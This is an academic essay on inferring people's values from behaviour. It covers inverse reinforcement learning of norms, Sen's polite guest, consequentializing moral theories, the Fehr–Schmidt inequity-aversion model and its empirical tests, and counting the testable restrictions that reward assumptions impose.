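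An infinite penalty handles this case but fails badly in others. Two plans that each carry some chance of a lie both have an expected value of minus infinity, so Anna would not care whether the chance was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. A lexically prior penalty avoids that problem, but she would then give up everything else she values to cut the chance from one in a million to one in two million. Hardly anyone who believes lying is always wrong lives like that. Perhaps they mean the rule to cover only lies they tell knowingly, not the risk of telling one later, but then the penalty must again depend on whether the lie is told now or in the future.

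### Rules about the past, and the case for explicit norms

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives the example of rent, which you have to pay today only if you haven't already paid it this month. If the state contains only the date and your bank balance, a reward that depends on the present state and action can't distinguish a tenant who has paid from one who hasn't. Many moral rules also depend on the past, such as the rule that you may keep a bicycle if you bought it but not if you stole it.

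Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, conclude that machines should learn norms as explicit rules instead of inferring them as rewards, as they had argued in 2017. They simulated a robot that should care for a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal was a request for care. At each step, the patient asked for care with probability 0.1 and withdrew consent with probability 0.1. The state recorded any signal at that step and whether the robot had given care at the previous step. In each of 500 trials, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm received 30 demonstrations of obedient behaviour, each 30 steps long, and learned a policy that was wrong at 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

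Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the errors to missing memory, since the state doesn't include the patient's latest signal once that signal has passed. But their description of the environment suggests another cause. The state includes the robot's previous action, so a robot that has obeyed so far can repeat that action until a new signal arrives. A reward for doing this depends only on the present state and action, and it would reproduce the demonstrated behaviour from the first signal on. The algorithm could not find this reward because it had one feature for each of the six states and none for actions. The next state in this environment depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the present state, so if the reward depends only on states, the same action is best in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

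The worry about memory is still sound. Repeating the previous action fails after a single mistake, because the robot then repeats the mistake until the next signal, and the tenant has no such trick. The modeller could add the missing fact to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which facts about the past will matter, and that knowing this would be almost the same as knowing the norm. Adding the entire past doesn't work either, because the robot would never see the same state twice, and a reward that may depend on the whole history can fit any behaviour.

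Their alternative is to search for a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". The patient's rule becomes that, after a request, the robot always gives care until the patient withdraws consent, and then gives none until the next request. Each rule comes with a small machine that stores only as much of the past as is needed to apply it. The search favours short rules and rules that the observed behaviour violates much less than random behaviour would. A rule that every possible behaviour satisfies gets no credit for fitting, whereas a free term in a reward carries no such penalty. People can also read and correct the rule. Kasenberg complains that an inferred reward is just a set of numbers attached to the states of one environment, which makes it hard to check or apply anywhere else.

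However, Kasenberg and colleagues did not show that their search could recover the patient's rule. They gave the rule to the demonstrator and expected that the search would take a long time to find it. In another experiment, they applied the search to agents that followed no norms and only collected random rewards on a grid of 16 squares. The search still found rules, and robots that followed those rules often earned nearly as much as the original agents. The researchers consider this a strength, because treating an agent as if it had norms can be useful even when it has none. But it also means that finding a norm that fits someone's behaviour doesn't show that the person follows it.

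### The guest who never takes the largest slice

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss a 1993 example from Amartya Sen. In a simple version, a polite guest offered a big, a medium and a small slice of cake takes the medium one. When offered only the medium and small slices, she takes the small one. No ranking of slices explains both choices, since she picks medium over small in one and small over medium in the other.

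She likes cake but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice on offer, so she isn't confused. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about a biscuit. People care whether taking it would be polite, and politeness isn't a property of the biscuit, so a model of their preferences needs to describe the options in more detail.

Suppose the big, medium and small slices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the guest, and being the largest on the plate lowers a slice's value to her by 5. With all three on the plate, their values are −2, 2 and 1, so she takes the medium one. If the big slice is gone, the medium slice is the largest and its value falls to −3, so she takes the small one. The model can be tested by adding a huge slice worth 4 to the original three. The big slice is then no longer the largest, so she should take it, and the model is wrong if she still refuses.

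A modeller can also redescribe the options without making any prediction. Dietrich and List consider building the whole context into each option, so that the medium slice offered with a big one and the medium slice offered without it count as different options. Every option then occurs in only one context, so some ranking always fits, but that ranking is a cumbersome list of the choices and doesn't explain them.

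In 1991 the philosopher John Broome argued that if outcomes can be redescribed in this way, any preferences can count as consistent, unless we limit which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. Someone who picks a cherry over an apple, an apple over a banana and a banana over a cherry can always claim that the cherry she picked is a different thing from the cherry she turned down. To call her inconsistent, we have to hold that this difference gives her no reason to prefer one cherry to the other. Most people would agree that it gives her none. They would also agree that taking a medium slice is greedier when it is the largest than when it is the second largest, and that this difference can justify a different choice. Both are judgements about what counts as a reason, and a person's choices alone can't establish them.

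Dietrich and List's own framework shows where this judgement is needed. They represent a moral theory by a list of the properties that matter in each context and a relation showing which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. The relevant properties of a slice are its size and whether it is the largest on offer, and avoiding the largest matters more to the guest than any gain in size. Size belongs to the slice itself, but being the largest also depends on what else is on the plate. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if every property that matters belongs to the option itself, so by their definition the guest's etiquette isn't consequentialist.

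Dietrich and List treat a case of Bernard Williams's in the same way as Anna's. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare the rest if a passer-by called Jim kills one of them. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. If it also matters whether the person choosing does the killing, and this outweighs any number of deaths, he should refuse. Portmore would say that Jim has his own ranking of outcomes, whereas Dietrich and List say that one of the relevant properties depends on who is choosing.

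This framework is more flexible than a ranking of options, but it can become empty. Dietrich and List acknowledge that it can represent any set of verdicts if any logically possible property may matter. One such property is "being the medium slice in this particular choice", which would account for only one decision. They suggest excluding such properties from the start. If a modeller fixes the list of properties before seeing the guest's choices, those choices could contradict the model, even if the weights are still unknown.

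### Same verdicts, different reasons

A principle that can be written as a ranking of outcomes may still not be about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dreier's recipe has equivalents for other theories. Kantians hold, roughly, that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we also assume that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness, we get a Kantian theory with all the verdicts of utilitarianism. A theologian could do the same with God's will. So being able to write a principle as a term in the reward is no more evidence for consequentialism than being able to restate it in Kantian terms is for Kant's theory. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that Dreier's recipe fails for standard Kantian ethics and for Aristotelian virtue ethics.

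Dreier thinks that, at this level of description, theories that give the same verdicts are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. Portmore and others answer that a moral theory should also explain what makes acts right. Schroeder mentions Frances Kamm's view that people are inviolable, and that this is why we may not harm one person to save several. No act can make a person more or less inviolable, so inviolability isn't a result that an act could promote. The consequentialized version replaces it with a penalty on violations, which may give the same verdicts for a different reason. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what a follower of Kamm will do, but it does matter for learning what she values.

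The usual procedure ranks the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones, so the ranking can't conflict with the verdicts it came from, just as a free fairness term can't conflict with the responder's acceptance rates. Portmore gives the ranking some content of its own by asking separately which outcomes a person ought to prefer, then looking for the best overall match between those judgements and judgements about right and wrong. Suppose a father believes that he ought to hand his daughter over to the police, and also that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. If right acts are the ones whose outcomes we ought to prefer, at least one of his beliefs is false.

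## Have fairness terms passed tests on data they were not fitted to?

Economists have tried to make fairness a constrained term, with a fixed form and only one or two numbers to estimate for each person. The best-known version comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people refuse low offers in ultimatum games but accept very uneven outcomes in experimental markets. They assumed that some people care only about money, while others also dislike inequality between themselves and the people they are dealing with. With two players, the utility of player i is

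U = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ is player i's own payoff in money and xⱼ is the other player's. The number α is how much player i minds each unit by which the other is ahead, and β is how much she minds each unit by which she is ahead herself. Fehr and Schmidt require β to be at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. A person with β = 1 would throw money away just to be less far ahead, which they find implausible.

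With α = 0.5, the formula gives the fairness interpretation of the responder's behaviour. If he accepts x units out of 10, the proposer gets 10 − 2x more than he does, so accepting is worth x − 0.5(10 − 2x) = 2x − 5 to him. This equals his log-odds of accepting when σ is 1, so a single value of α reproduces all five acceptance rates.

The constrained term also applies to offers he has never seen. If the sum is 20 and the proposer offers 4, she would be ahead by 12, so accepting is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and he would be predicted to accept about 12 per cent of the time. The prediction would be 95 per cent if he reacted only to the number of units and 27 per cent if he reacted only to the share. A free term would give no prediction. The responder is invented, so experiments are needed to show whether real people behave like this.

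### Taking the numbers to other games

A responder who makes no mistakes accepts a share s of the money if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least 0, or equivalently if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt used this threshold to choose values of α that matched the published ultimatum experiments. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have α = 0 and accept any offer, 30 per cent have α = 0.5 and insist on at least a quarter, 30 per cent have α = 1 and insist on at least a third, and 10 per cent have α = 4 and insist on at least four ninths. They chose β to match the proposers' offers, with 30 per cent of people at 0, 30 per cent at 0.25 and 40 per cent at 0.6.

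Offers are weaker evidence than acceptances, because a proposer may be generous only for fear of rejection. With these responders, a proposer who cares only about money earns the most on average by offering a third, which 90 per cent of them accept. Fehr and Schmidt allow for this, but they assume that proposers know how common each type of responder is. If a selfish proposer wrongly believed that everyone insists on four ninths, he would offer that much, and their method would classify him as disliking being ahead.

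They then applied the same numbers to four other games. In one market game, several proposers compete to make an offer to a single responder, and the model implies that the responder gets everything, whatever the values of α and β. In another, five responders compete for one offer. They should end up accepting an offer of zero if at least one of them has α = 0, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. In the last round of the experiment, 71 per cent of responders accepted an offer of zero.

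In the third game, which concerns a public good, four players decide how much to put into a common pot. Each unit contributed pays 0.5 to every player, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor money. The model implies that contributions can last only if all four players have β above 0.5, which happens in fewer than 3 per cent of groups. Across the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round.

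These results are roughly what the fairness model predicts, but a model in which everyone cares only about money predicts zero contributions and the same two market outcomes. The fairness model could have failed these tests, so passing them is some evidence for it, but no reason to prefer it to the selfish model.

The fourth game adds a stage to the public good game in which players can pay to reduce the payoffs of others. If all players were selfish, none would pay to punish, so nobody would fear punishment or contribute. In the experiment, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt calculate a 61.1 per cent chance that a random group of four contains people whose willingness to punish could sustain full contributions.

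However, that figure is the chance that the model *allows* full contributions. When its conditions hold, every level of contribution is an equilibrium, so low contributions would not have contradicted it. The calculation also depends on which α goes with which β. In one of Fehr and Schmidt's examples, full contributions are possible if the players believe that someone in the group has α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6. They assigned β = 0.6 to the people with α = 4. If those people had β = 0 instead, nobody would meet the condition, and the ultimatum data can't rule this out because responders reveal α and proposers reveal β.

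Fehr and Schmidt called their test "rather crude". They took their model's parameter values from one game and checked them against others, which is better than fitting every game separately. But they already knew the results of all these games when they designed the model, and they had looked for a formula that would fit the whole pattern.

The model did worse on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Giving away a unit costs the dictator 1 and reduces her lead by 2, so she should split the money evenly if β is above 0.5 and keep all of it if β is below that. With the 1999 numbers, 40 per cent of dictators should give half and 60 per cent nothing. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent gave half, 20 per cent gave nothing and 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that the data clearly refuted their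 prediction, and proposed that each extra unit of lead may bother people more than the last.

### The dispute over the parameters

The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked attacked this way of working in *Experimental economics* (2010), using inequity aversion as a case study in what experimental economists should do more rigorously. *On Inequity Aversion* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2009), a reply to that article, quotes its central charge that Fehr and Schmidt "change the parameters of their model when new data needs to be accommodated."

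The parameters did change in three later papers on contracts, where Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors replaced the four types of people with two. In the new version, 60 per cent of people care only about money, and the other 40 per cent have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt reply that they simplified the model because games with several stages are very tedious to solve with four types. They also point out that they used the same two types in all three papers, although fitting each game separately would have been easier.

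The second point is a good answer to the charge that they retuned the model for every new game. The first is less convincing, because the simplification changes the model's predictions for the ultimatum game, where the original numbers came from. The share of responders who reject an offer of a fifth of the money falls from 70 per cent with the original four types to 40 per cent with the two new ones. The new version keeps the share of people with β = 0.6 at 40 per cent, which may matter more when employers decide whether to pay a bonus. Even so, the later papers use a different distribution from the 1999 one, so they don't test it.

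Fehr and Schmidt say that they never meant them as tests. In one of the experiments, an employer could offer either a generous wage in advance, in the hope of hard work, or a voluntary bonus afterwards. The model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and an average wage of 15.0, and the experimenters observed 5.2 and 15.0. It also predicted an average bonus of 6.2, but employers paid 10.4 on average. Many paid bonuses that were above zero but too small to equalise payoffs, and some rewarded the same level of effort only some of the time. Fehr and Schmidt therefore defend the model as a guide to averages, and note that if theories had to predict every choice, a single exception would refute any theory of social behaviour.

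Their best example does not depend on the choice of parameters. They prove that, for every distribution of selfish and fair people the model allows, bonus contracts do better than trust in advance, and 87.8 per cent of the contracts offered were bonus contracts. But they describe this result as a pattern that the theory helped them understand, so it isn't clear that they predicted it before running the experiment.

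Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had taken their data on punishment from groups that stayed together, which contributed more than groups whose members changed. Fehr and Schmidt answered that the model allows any level of contribution, so lower contributions would also have been consistent with it. This defends the model, but it also makes the punishment game a much weaker test than the comparison of 61 with 80 per cent suggests.

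Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defend the model by arguing that it doesn't matter how Fehr and Schmidt chose their parameter values as long as the values also fit other data. This is correct for data collected afterwards, but how they chose the values does matter for results already known in 1999, because someone who tries many combinations of games and parameters can find some that agree by chance.

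Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms. They suggested that people bring various norms into the laboratory, that the description of the game triggers one of them, and that behaviour then settles at or moves towards a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Fehr and Schmidt replied that this explains nothing if an economist can pick the norm after seeing the behaviour. Hodgson makes the same objection to utility. Fehr and Schmidt are right about the ultimatum game, where any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium for people who want money is mutual defection, so the account does rule something out. In a rejoinder with the same title as their article, Binmore and Shaked report that somewhat less than half of inexperienced players defect, but about 90 per cent do after roughly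 ten trials.

The rejoinder also claims that neither reply challenged any fact in the case study. Fehr and Schmidt disputed what the change of parameters meant, but did not deny making it.

### Changing one feature of the ultimatum game

A better test keeps the formula and changes something about the game. Eckel and Gintis describe several such experiments. In another, reported in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) held an offer fixed and varied what else the proposer could have offered. The table compares what real people did with the predictions for the responder with α = 0.5.

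| Change to the game | Prediction with α = 0.5 | What real responders did |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is 50 times larger | He still insists on about a quarter | The lowest share they would accept fell from 34–35% to 28–30% in France, and from 16–20% to 11–15% in Romania |
| Rejecting costs only the responder, and the proposer keeps her share | He accepts an offer of 2 out of 10 95% of the time, up from 27% | They rarely rejected offers |
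| A computer picks the offer, and the responder knows this | He still accepts an offer of 2 out of 10 27% of the time | They rejected low offers less often |
| The proposer had different alternatives | He still accepts an offer of 2 out of 10 27% of the time | They rejected the same offer at different rates |

The model does fairly well when the sum increases. Munier and Zaharia's study, the source of that row, began with stakes of about $7 and raised them fiftyfold. A responder who wanted a fixed amount of money would then have accepted a fiftieth of the original share, but these responders lowered their demands by only about five or six percentage points. Their α still changed somewhat, and for a French responder in the middle of the range it would have fallen from about 1.1 to 0.7.

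The second row is the model's most impressive success. The proposer keeps her 8 units even if the responder rejects, so rejecting increases the inequality. It is worth 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4, compared with −1 for accepting. Accepting is better by s(1 + α) for any offer s. The experiment dates from 1995, so this was not a forecast, but no choice of α could have made the model predict frequent rejections. The free term from the original game, carried over unchanged, would still give 27 per cent acceptance, and so would the earlier reading on which anger lowers the responder's log-odds. However, if anger instead makes the responder want to hurt the proposer, he would also have no reason to reject, because rejecting does not reduce her payoff.

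The last two rows are failures with the same cause. In the model, the responder cares only about who ends up with how much. An offer of 2 out of 10 may seem meaner when the proposer could have offered an even split than when the only alternative was to offer nothing. The final payoffs are the same in both cases, so the model must predict the same response. Falk and colleagues found that rejection rates varied systematically with the alternatives, and concluded that no model based only on the distribution of money can fully capture how people retaliate. Like the polite guest choosing a slice of cake, these responders seem to judge an offer partly by what the alternatives were.

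There was some reason to expect this failure. In 1993 Matthew Rabin published a model in which people want to be kind to those who mean well and to hurt those who don't. Fehr and Schmidt agreed in 1999 that intentions matter, but left them out of their formula because Rabin's model applied only to two-person games and was much harder to use.

### The price of giving

Economists can test whether generous choices follow any stable preference over payoffs before asking which fairness term is right. Eckel and Gintis report that James Andreoni and John Miller did this in 2002 with a dictator game in which the experimenter taxed or subsidised the gift. Andreoni and Miller checked the choices against a consistency condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

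The following choices would break the axiom. A dictator divides 12 tokens between herself and another person in each of two tasks. In the first task, each token is worth 1 to her if she keeps it and 2 to the other person if she passes it on. She keeps 10 tokens, so she gets 10 and the other person gets 4. In the second task, each token is worth 2 to her if she keeps it and 1 to the other person if she passes it on. She keeps 2 tokens, so she gets 4 and the other person gets 10.

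No ranking of payoffs fits both of her choices if she prefers more money for herself when the other person's payoff stays the same. In the first task she chose (10, 4), meaning 10 for herself and 4 for the other person, over (7, 10). She would prefer (7, 10) to (4, 10), so she must prefer (10, 4) to (4, 10). In the second task she chose (4, 10) over (16, 4). She would prefer (16, 4) to (10, 4), so she must prefer (4, 10) to (10, 4), which contradicts the preference inferred from the first task.

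The general axiom extends this to chains of choices. If someone chose A when she could have afforded B, B when she could have afforded C, and so on, she must never choose the last option in the chain when she could have afforded A with something to spare. A theorem by Sydney Afriat shows that, for ordinary budgets, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function that always favours having more can explain them. This explanation is testable because the utility function must stay the same when the price changes.

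According to Eckel and Gintis, people's choices in the experiment satisfied the axiom. This is evidence that giving follows a stable preference, but it doesn't identify the preference as a sense of fairness. Nor does the axiom imply, as Eckel and Gintis think it does, that people who neither keep everything nor give everything away will give less when giving becomes more expensive. Suppose a dictator with 12 tokens keeps 10 and gives 2 when gifts are doubled, so the other person receives 4, but keeps 7 and gives 5 when gifts are not doubled. Her choices satisfy the axiom, although the other person receives more at the higher price. The field experiments on charitable donations that Eckel and Gintis cite are better evidence for a price effect.

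Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes a much sharper prediction. Someone with β = 0.6 should equalise payoffs when a token is worth the same to both people, and also when it is worth twice as much to the other person. If a token is worth 2 to her and only 1 to the other person, she loses 2 by giving it away and reduces her lead by 3. That reduction is worth only 1.8 to her, so she should give nothing. The dictator experiments already contradict the prediction that people either equalise payoffs or give nothing, since many give something in between.

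### Do a person's numbers stay the same?

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed estimating each person's α and β in one game and then predicting the same person's behaviour in others, which they called one of the most interesting tests of their theory. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann published such a test in 2011, in which the same people played an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public good game. Inequity aversion predicted behaviour reasonably well on average, but less well for individuals.

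A model can predict average behaviour correctly without having learned each person's values. Its errors about different people may cancel out, or each game may have about as many generous people as the model predicts, even if they are not the same people each time. Accuracy of this kind would not help an assistant that has watched the responder play one game and must act for him in another.

Other researchers have estimated the parameters in different groups, and Eckel and Gintis collected the results. The table shows them with standard errors in brackets, unless otherwise noted.

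| People and task | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Average implied by the 1999 distribution | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Dutch adults, ultimatum game | 1.892 (0.640) | 0.801 (0.921) |
| Highly educated Dutch adults under 35, ultimatum game | 1.018 (0.325) | −0.271 (0.503) |
| Student proposers, alternating offers | 0.84 (0.160) | 0.66 (0.080) |
| Student responders, alternating offers | 0.84 (0.160) | 0.12 (0.020) |
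| Students, bargaining after one side has invested | 0.31 (95% interval 0 to 1.2) | 0.36 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.5) |
| Students, willingness to pay for equality | 0.952 (standard deviation 1.039) | 0.344 (standard deviation 0.294) |

Eckel and Gintis conclude that most of the estimates don't differ significantly from Fehr and Schmidt's. That is partly because many are imprecise. Taken at face value, someone with an α of 0.31 accepts anything above 19 per cent of the sum, while someone with an α of 1.892 insists on almost 40 per cent. They also say that α is always significantly above zero, but the interval for one student group starts at zero.

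The estimates for proposers and responders are precise, but they are a problem for the model. β is 0.66 for students who make offers and 0.12 for students who respond to them. If β measures a lasting dislike of being ahead, and chance decides who plays which role, it shouldn't depend on the role. Eckel and Gintis take the difference as confirmation that the environment affects how much people care about inequality. They may be right, but a modeller who lets β depend on the environment can't use the estimate in a new one without a rule for how β changes.

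What people consider fair also changes with experience. Eckel and Gintis describe an experiment by Harrison and McCabe in which responders who saw unusually low offers began to accept lower offers themselves. An α estimated at the start of that experiment would have predicted too many rejections by the end.

### Which additions predicted something new?

Economists have responded to these failures by adding terms. An added term has predicted something new if the economist specified it before seeing the result, the older model predicted a different result, and the result could have contradicted the new term. A term chosen to match a known result is a repair, and it has no support until it passes another test.

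The suggestion that people mind each extra unit of lead more than the last was a repair to the fairness term. Suppose a dictator with 10 units loses k times the square of her lead. The marginal cost of giving equals its marginal benefit when she gives 5 − 1/(8k), and she gives nothing if that number is negative. By choosing k, a modeller can fit any gift from 0 to almost half. Once k is fixed, though, the model makes a risky prediction that her lead will stay the same when the sum doubles. A dictator who gives 2.5 out of 10 leads by 5, so she should give 7.5 out of 20. As the sum grows, everyone who gives at all should approach an even split. Eckel and Gintis report that giving in dictator games is robust to the size of the stakes, and in rural Mexico people gave strangers an average of 26 per cent of a sum worth two days' income. These results count against the squared version but not against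 every other curve. Fehr and Schmidt later avoided the curved model because it was harder to use and had more freedom to fit the data.

Fairness models have predicted better when they allow for errors in people's choices. Eckel and Gintis report that Fischbacher and colleagues combined fairness concerns that vary between people with decision errors, and that their model correctly predicted the direction of every effect of changing the amount of competition. It also predicted the amounts accurately in most of the games, but not in those where responders compete. This success could be attributed entirely to the fairness term only if a model of selfish people who make errors failed on the same data.

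Intentions partly meet the standard. Ten years before Falk and colleagues varied the proposer's alternatives, Rabin had proposed that people respond to kind and hostile intentions. His idea implied that the alternatives could matter, while inequity aversion implied that they could not. The working-paper version, *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, adds that models with both intentions and a concern for distribution are consistent with the results. That is a weaker test than predicting how much each alternative will change the rejection rate.

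*A stress test of fairness measures in models of social utility* used another ultimatum experiment to compare two measures of fairness, one based on relative payoffs and one based on the kindness of the proposer's action. The results contradicted the payoff measure, but they also moved in the opposite direction to the kindness measure's prediction. A third measure, which compares payoffs with a reference point that depends on the available actions, gave what the paper calls a first approximation to the data. Because this measure was introduced to explain these results, it still needs to be tested on another game.

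Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a broader model in 2002 that also includes concern for the total payoff and for whoever is worst off. Eckel and Gintis say that it fits a wide range of allocation games better because it is more general. But extra terms can improve the fit even if they describe nothing real, so the models need to be compared on games they were not fitted to. Engelmann and Strobel designed three-person games to distinguish this model from inequity aversion and a related theory, and none of the three explained more than a fraction of the variation.

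Eckel and Gintis propose that people take their standard of fairness from the social norms that a situation brings to mind. They say that every economic experiment so far agrees with this account, but they don't say which results would contradict it. The account becomes testable if someone measures the norms separately. Krupka and Weber found a way to do this in 2008 by asking about the norm for a game independently of how people played it, and the norms they measured shifted from game to game in line with actual behaviour. Eckel and Gintis also predict that responders will demand more after playing in conditions where low offers are rare, since responders accept less after seeing many low offers. As far as they knew in 2009, nobody had run that experiment.

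## Which constraints on the reward make predictions that can fail?

Inequity aversion could fail its tests because Fehr and Schmidt had fixed its form and left only two parameters per person to estimate. A modeller can often work out in advance, mostly by counting, how much room a constraint leaves for data to contradict the model.

Suppose a nurse looks after three wards, A, B and C. The state is the ward she is in, and after each visit she chooses which ward to visit next, possibly the same one. Her reward may depend on both the ward she is in and the one she chooses, so it consists of 9 numbers. She chooses by softmax with σ = 1, and an observer knows σ, her discount factor and where each action leads.

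In each ward her three choice probabilities sum to 1, so two are free, which gives her policy 6 free probabilities across the three wards. By the identification theorem, these determine 6 dimensions of her reward and leave 3 open, one for each ward's potential. Nothing is left to test, because some reward would have fitted any other 6 probabilities just as well.

A second environment changes this. Suppose her shift ends after each visit with a chance of 10 per cent on long days and 50 per cent on short days, and she knows which kind of day it is. If she doesn't discount the future for any other reason, her discount factor is 0.9 on long days and 0.5 on short ones. The two policies contain 12 free probabilities. If her reward is the same on both kinds of day, these probabilities can determine only 8 of its 9 numbers, since adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. That leaves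 12 − 8 = 4 over-identifying restrictions, conditions the probabilities must satisfy if the model is true.

In this example we can write the restrictions down. When she is in ward s, her log-odds of choosing A over B are

r(s, A) − r(s, B) + γ[V(A) − V(B)].

Only the last part differs between long and short days, and it doesn't depend on where she starts. So if short days raise her log-odds of choosing A over B by 0.4 when she is in A, they must also raise them by 0.4 when she is in B or C. There are 6 such changes, two in each ward, but the model allows only 2 different values, so the other 4 must match.

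Now suppose the modeller adds a term for duty to patients and lets it differ between long and short days. The reward then has 18 numbers and can fit any 12 probabilities, so none of the 4 restrictions remains.

A smaller addition to the reward removes fewer restrictions, but it can cause problems that the tests don't detect. One extra number for going from C to A on short days removes one of the 4 restrictions. An extra reward for going to A from *any* ward on short days removes none, because it shifts the log-odds equally in every ward, but the data then can't separate this duty from the rest of the reward. If the duty exists and is worth 1, a model that omits it will pass every test. Yet compared with moves between B and C, its estimated reward will be 2.25 too high for going to A from another ward and 2.5 too low for leaving A.

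### The general count

With n states and k actions in each, m environments provide mn(k − 1) free probabilities. If the environments differ enough to determine a common reward up to a constant, the number of restrictions is

mn(k − 1) − (nk − 1).

For two environments this simplifies to n(k − 2) + 1, which is 4 for the nurse. Adding a third kind of day would raise that to 10.

Whether two environments differ enough depends on the rank ρ of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent columns. The matrix has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state in each environment. In the row for state s and action a, the column for state x contains 1 − γ p(x | s, a) if s = x and −γ p(x | s, a) otherwise, which is the amount that a potential of 1 at x would subtract from the reward. The data determine nk − 2n + ρ dimensions of the reward and leave nk − ρ restrictions.

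The rank can't exceed 2n − 1, because constant potentials in the two environments can always cancel. The nurse's long and short days reach this maximum of 5. If the two kinds of day were identical, the rank would be only 3, and the formula would give 6 restrictions instead of 4. Those 6 restrictions would require her to behave the same way on both, which even the log-probability reward predicts. Each new dimension of the reward that the second environment reveals leaves one fewer restriction, so having more restrictions doesn't by itself make a better test.

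The condition comes from Cao and colleagues, who state it as a system of linear equations. They also warn that the system's matrix should not be close to having a lower rank, as it was in the example of the door that jams once in a hundred pushes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents and separately covers the case where two agents differ only in their discount factors, as the nurse does on her two kinds of day.

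Observed frequencies never satisfy the restrictions exactly, so the usual check is to fit one common reward, then a separate reward for each environment, and compare the log-likelihoods. If the nurse's 4 restrictions hold, twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 9.49 in only about 5 per cent of large samples.

The count doesn't apply to a perfectly optimal agent. A constant reward is consistent with whatever such an agent does in any experiment, so the claim that one reward explains all the experiments can't fail unless the modeller excludes constant rewards. Amin and Singh add that no algorithm is guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent without misjudging other agents, because an indifferent agent may act exactly like one with real preferences.

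The table gives the count for several assumptions about the nurse. Each count is correct if the data determine every number the assumption leaves open except, in some cases, a constant.

| Assumption about the reward | Restrictions from long days alone | Restrictions from long and short days |
|---|---|---|
| May differ between the two kinds of day | 0 | 0 |
| Same on both | 0 | 4 |
| Same on both, and some rewards are likelier than others | 0 | 4 |
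| Same on both, and one action in each ward has a known reward | 0 | 6 |
| Same on both, and depends only on the ward she is in | 4 | 10 |
| Same on both, and is a weighted sum of two features chosen in advance | 4 | 10 |

### Limiting what the reward may depend on

If the nurse's reward depends only on the ward she is in, her log-odds of choosing A over B must be the same in all three wards. Long days alone give 4 such restrictions. A nurse who avoids the long corridor between B and C would violate them. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind exists only if a set of linear equations has a solution. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so for most policies no such reward exists.

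A state-only reward can fail the test only if there are enough choices. The choice at the open door had one free probability and one unknown difference between rewards, so a state-only reward was bound to fit. A state-only reward that passes the test can still be ambiguous. If the nurse always alternated between wards by day and on-call rooms by night, and γ were 0.9, we could add 1 to the reward of every ward, subtract about 1.11 from that of every room, and still predict the same behaviour.

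When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that depends on actions as little as possible, in a least-squares sense. That reward may be a useful description, but a modeller who adopts it has dropped the state-only assumption and should report that the assumption failed.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is often too strong a constraint for moral terms, because many moral rules are about what a person does. A state-only reward can't penalise Anna for lying unless the state records that she has just lied. But if the modeller makes each new state record the last state and action, a state-only reward can represent any reward for actions, so the constraint no longer excludes anything.

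A more flexible approach is to list the inputs that the reward may use and exclude everything else. An excluded variable may affect what happens next, but not the immediate reward. For example, the chance that the nurse's shift will end affects her future but not what a visit is worth. To test the exclusion, the modeller changes the excluded variable and checks whether behaviour changes only as much as the altered future implies. Rawat and Rust report that, if people's beliefs match the true probabilities, certain restrictions on rewards can also identify the discount factor. But if the modeller uses a restriction to estimate the discount factor, that restriction can no longer serve as a test.

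When a model omits facts about people's circumstances, the effects of those facts can be mistaken for values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors, unavailable alternatives and the effects of how people were selected for the sample. Suppose a driver chooses a residential street over the main road 80 per cent of the time when both are open, but unrecorded roadworks close the street on half of all days. The records show him taking it only 40 per cent of the time, so a softmax model fitted to them assigns the main road a higher reward. Someone looking for moral terms in the reward could easily interpret this as consideration for the residents.

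### Few parameters

A reward can also be a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of urgent patients in the chosen ward and the length of the walk. Fitting 6 probabilities with two weights leaves 4 restrictions, so the model can't reproduce most sets of probabilities.

Limiting the number of parameters does little to constrain the reward, though, if the modeller chooses the features after seeing the behaviour. The log-probability reward has only one parameter, σ, but its single feature is the behaviour itself.

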